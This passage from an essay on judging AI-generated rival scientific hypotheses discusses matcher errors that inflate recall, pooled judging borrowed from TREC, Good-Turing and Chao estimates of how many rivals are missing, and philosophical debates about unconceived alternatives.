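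Partial credit avoids some of these yes-or-no decisions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) rates the structure of a proposed law on five levels. Its judge matched the experts' rating exactly 66.7% of the time, but a weighted kappa of 0.84 indicates that most of its misses were small. This level of agreement is good enough for an average over many cases, but less reassuring if the tester counts every rating above some level as a hit.

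As with long lists of diagnoses, false matches inflate recall, because each proposal gets a chance to match each member of the pool. Suppose a pool has 20 rivals, and a generator makes ten proposals that include four of them, so its true recall is 20%. The matcher recognises every true match but also accepts a false one with probability f. Each of the 16 missing rivals then has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰ of being credited by mistake:

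measured recall = (4 + 16 · [1 − (1 − f)¹⁰]) / 20

Measured recall is 28% with f = 0.01 and 52% with f = 0.05. The formula treats the errors as independent, but they won't be if one vague proposal matches half the pool.

This is a reason for caution about some high scores. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) splits hypotheses into small claims and measures how similar these are to the conclusions of 45 papers on materials. Given only a paper's topic and research question, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 0.7 (F1 combines the share of the model's claims that match with the share of the paper's claims that it covers). GPT-5.4 may have guessed well, but two hypotheses about the same material will share many small claims even if they disagree on the one that matters. A tester could check by scoring the same hypotheses against a different paper on the same topic. If that gave 0.6, most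 of the 0.7 would come from the topic.

### Good rivals outside the pool

Even a perfect matcher marks a good rival as an error if the pool doesn't contain it. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own experiments have this problem. A model gets credit only for naming the exact material or DNA edit on record, although a different material might meet the same requirements.

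Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with the same problem for decades. Nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 1992, uses pooled judging. Each system submits a ranked list of documents for a query. The organisers merge the top entries, typically 100 per system, into one pool, and human assessors judge every document in it. A document that only one system found still counts if the assessors think it relevant.

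For rival hypotheses, the tester would merge the rivals from the literature with those proposed by several generators and some human experts, remove the proposers' names, and have judges assess each rival once. Suppose the literature supplies five serious rivals, and generator A proposes four: two of those five, one that is good but new, and one that is bad. Measured against the literature alone, A's recall is 2/5 and half of its proposals count as errors. Pooled judging adds the new rival to the list, making six serious rivals, so A's recall rises to 3/6 and a quarter of its proposals count as errors. Generator B, which listed the five published rivals, drops from 5/5 to 5/6.

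Pooling can underrate a system that didn't contribute to the pool, because the system may find relevant documents that nobody judged, and the usual rule counts those as irrelevant. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Justin Zobel tested this by removing from the pool the documents that only one system had contributed and then rescoring that system as if it were a newcomer. He found that the rankings of systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because the assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. In 2004, Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed a measure that ignores unjudged documents. A tester with only a handful of rivals per question can avoid this problem by having the judges assess every new proposal.

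### Estimating how many are missing

If many people or systems propose rivals independently, the number of repeats gives some idea of how many rivals are still missing. The list contains nearly everything these sources would produce when almost every new proposal repeats an old one, but if many rivals have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

Suppose a tester collects 40 proposals and finds 20 distinct rivals among them. Twelve appeared once and four appeared twice, so the remaining four account for the other 20 proposals. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next proposal will be a new rival:

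unseen probability ≈ rivals seen once / proposals = 12/40 = 0.30

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator (1984) gives the number of rivals that have not appeared:

unseen rivals ≈ (rivals seen once)² / (2 × rivals seen twice) = 12² / (2 × 4) = 18

There would be about 38 rivals in all. The 18 unseen ones have a combined probability of about 0.30, so each would come up on average about once in 60 proposals. The standard error of the 0.30 is about 0.10, and Chao's figure is a lower bound that assumes the unseen rivals are all about as likely to come up as the rare ones already seen.

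Both figures are also sensitive to how rivals are matched. If two of the 12 rivals seen once are paraphrases of each other, ten rivals have appeared once and five twice. The unseen probability then falls to 0.25, and the estimated number of unseen rivals falls from 18 to 10.

The unseen probability of 0.30 is how often the sources would propose a rival that isn't already on the list. It is not the chance that the strongest rival is missing, because a rival that people rarely think of may be weak or strong. If the missing rivals are mostly far-fetched, the list could still have a strength gap of zero.

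### Sources that think alike

The estimates assume independent proposals from the same population, but real contributors read each other's proposals. In *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed built a pool of alternative courses of action from users' replies to 106 requests for advice posted on Reddit. This gives many contributors per question, but people who reply can see earlier suggestions and may repeat or deliberately avoid them.

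Shared assumptions cause a larger error, because they lower the estimate when the pool is missing the most rivals. Suppose all 40 proposals came from one school of thought, and the field has a second school of the same size whose rivals don't overlap with the first's. The chance that a proposal from a random member of the field is a new rival is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, more than twice the estimate of 0.30. No formula can correct for this using the 40 proposals alone, because they contain no information about the second school.

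If a tester had asked 40 American geologists in 1935 to explain the shared fossils of Africa and South America, nearly all might have named some kind of land bridge. If no rival had been named only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next geologist would name a new one would be zero, even though every proposal assumed that the continents had not moved.

Language models have the same problem. Forty samples from one model only help the tester estimate what else that model would eventually generate, which can be very little when a few hypotheses take most of the probability, as the coverage bound for HypoSpace showed. Sampling several models helps less than it seems to if they were trained on much the same text. A tester can check for this by computing the estimate from one group of sources, then counting how many proposals from a different group, such as researchers in a neighbouring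 field, are new. If the estimate was 0.30 and 60% of the second group's proposals are new, the sources in the first group tend to miss the same hypotheses.

Uzunoglu and colleagues apply the Good-Turing idea to what a model reads instead of what it proposes. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a "monofact", and the share of monofacts estimates how much of the subject the data have missed. A discovery is by definition something the training data lack, so it has to come from that missing part. But so do false inventions. The theory therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Ignoring error terms, the probability that the model puts on discoveries then lies between

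α · (1 − ρ) · μ and β · μ

where μ is the monofact rate and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the range is 0.015 to 0.15. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are hard to estimate.

They tested the idea by training two open models on sets of materials or DNA sequences with monofact rates from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, a higher rate led to more exact discoveries, and this held in a further test where every training set contained the same number of chemical systems. The relationship disappeared when they trained the models for three or five passes through the data, which made the models' probabilities less realistic.

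These results concern how to train a generator and don't show how complete a pool of rivals is, but part of the argument applies here. The proportion of true to false statements on the frontier depends on the subject. If each statement has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one false invention for every discovery. A rival generator that goes beyond the published pool will therefore produce many bad rivals along with the good ones. A high share of proposals outside the pool is not in itself evidence of failure or originality, and the proposals must be judged to distinguish between them.

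### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science were arguing about unlisted rivals before anyone tried to count them. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen criticised inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He argued that people can choose only among the hypotheses they have thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, they need a separate reason to think that one of those hypotheses is true.

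Peter Lipton replied in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that this concedes too much. Van Fraassen allows, at least for the sake of argument, that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably. But they rank them using background theories, and the ranking wouldn't be reliable unless those theories were mostly true. Scientists chose the background theories by the same method, so the truth must often have been among the hypotheses they ranked. Stathis Psillos argued similarly in 1996 that background knowledge rules out most conceivable hypotheses before ranking begins, which makes a bad lot less likely. A sceptic can answer that the background theories are themselves in doubt. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age followed well from the physics of his day, but that physics was incomplete.

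Van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply if "available" means "published by 2026", because the strongest published rival is then the strongest available one even if every published explanation is false. The objection applies when someone claims that no stronger rival exists, or treats probabilities calculated over a list as if the list were complete. Suppose the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and its only listed rival 0.4. If there is a 0.3 chance that the truth is something unlisted, these fall to 0.42 and 0.28. The listed rival is still the strongest unless a single unlisted hypothesis holds nearly all of the remaining 0.3.

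Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives historical reasons for taking that remainder seriously. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds particles which collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that because scientists have missed such theories so often, they are probably missing some now.

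Critics such as Michael Devitt reply that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, with better instruments and methods, so the nineteenth-century record is a poor guide to how much scientists miss today. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists more conservative about the theories they explore. Neither side can count the theories that scientists today have failed to conceive.

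For a rival generator, Stanford's argument is more troubling than van Fraassen's. It implies that some missing rivals are strong on the present evidence and that everyone misses the same ones, in which case repeats give false reassurance. In fields where theories have often been replaced, this makes it very hard to defend the claim that a rival is the strongest the evidence supports, though it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the rival is the strongest anyone has proposed.

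Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They show that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can count as evidence for the theory under certain conditions. The person assessing the theory must be uncertain how many suitable alternatives exist. A larger number must make it less likely that the search fails and less likely that the theory is adequate. Finally, the failure must affect the theory's probability only through the number of alternatives. The failed search then suggests that there are few alternatives, which makes the theory more probable.

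The same reasoning applies to the claim that no stronger rival exists. Let q be the probability of that claim before a search, and d the chance that the search would find a stronger rival if there were one. After a search that finds nothing,

P(no stronger rival) = q / (q + (1 − q) · (1 − d))

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.83. With d = 0.1, it rises only to 0.53.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger recognise that a search may also fail because the problem is hard, which limits how much the failure proves. In the formula, a hard problem means a small d. Someone certain that there are infinitely many alternatives learns nothing from a failed search, and someone persuaded by Stanford may also start with a low q. If q is 0.2, even a failed search with d = 0.8 raises the probability only to 0.56.

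A tester can estimate d by running the same generator on past disputes in which a stronger rival existed and counting how often it finds one. But somebody eventually thought of all those rivals, so the estimate is too high for rivals the field cannot yet imagine. If neither the generator nor anyone it learned from could think of a rival, d is zero for that rival, and the search does not change the probability that such a rival exists.
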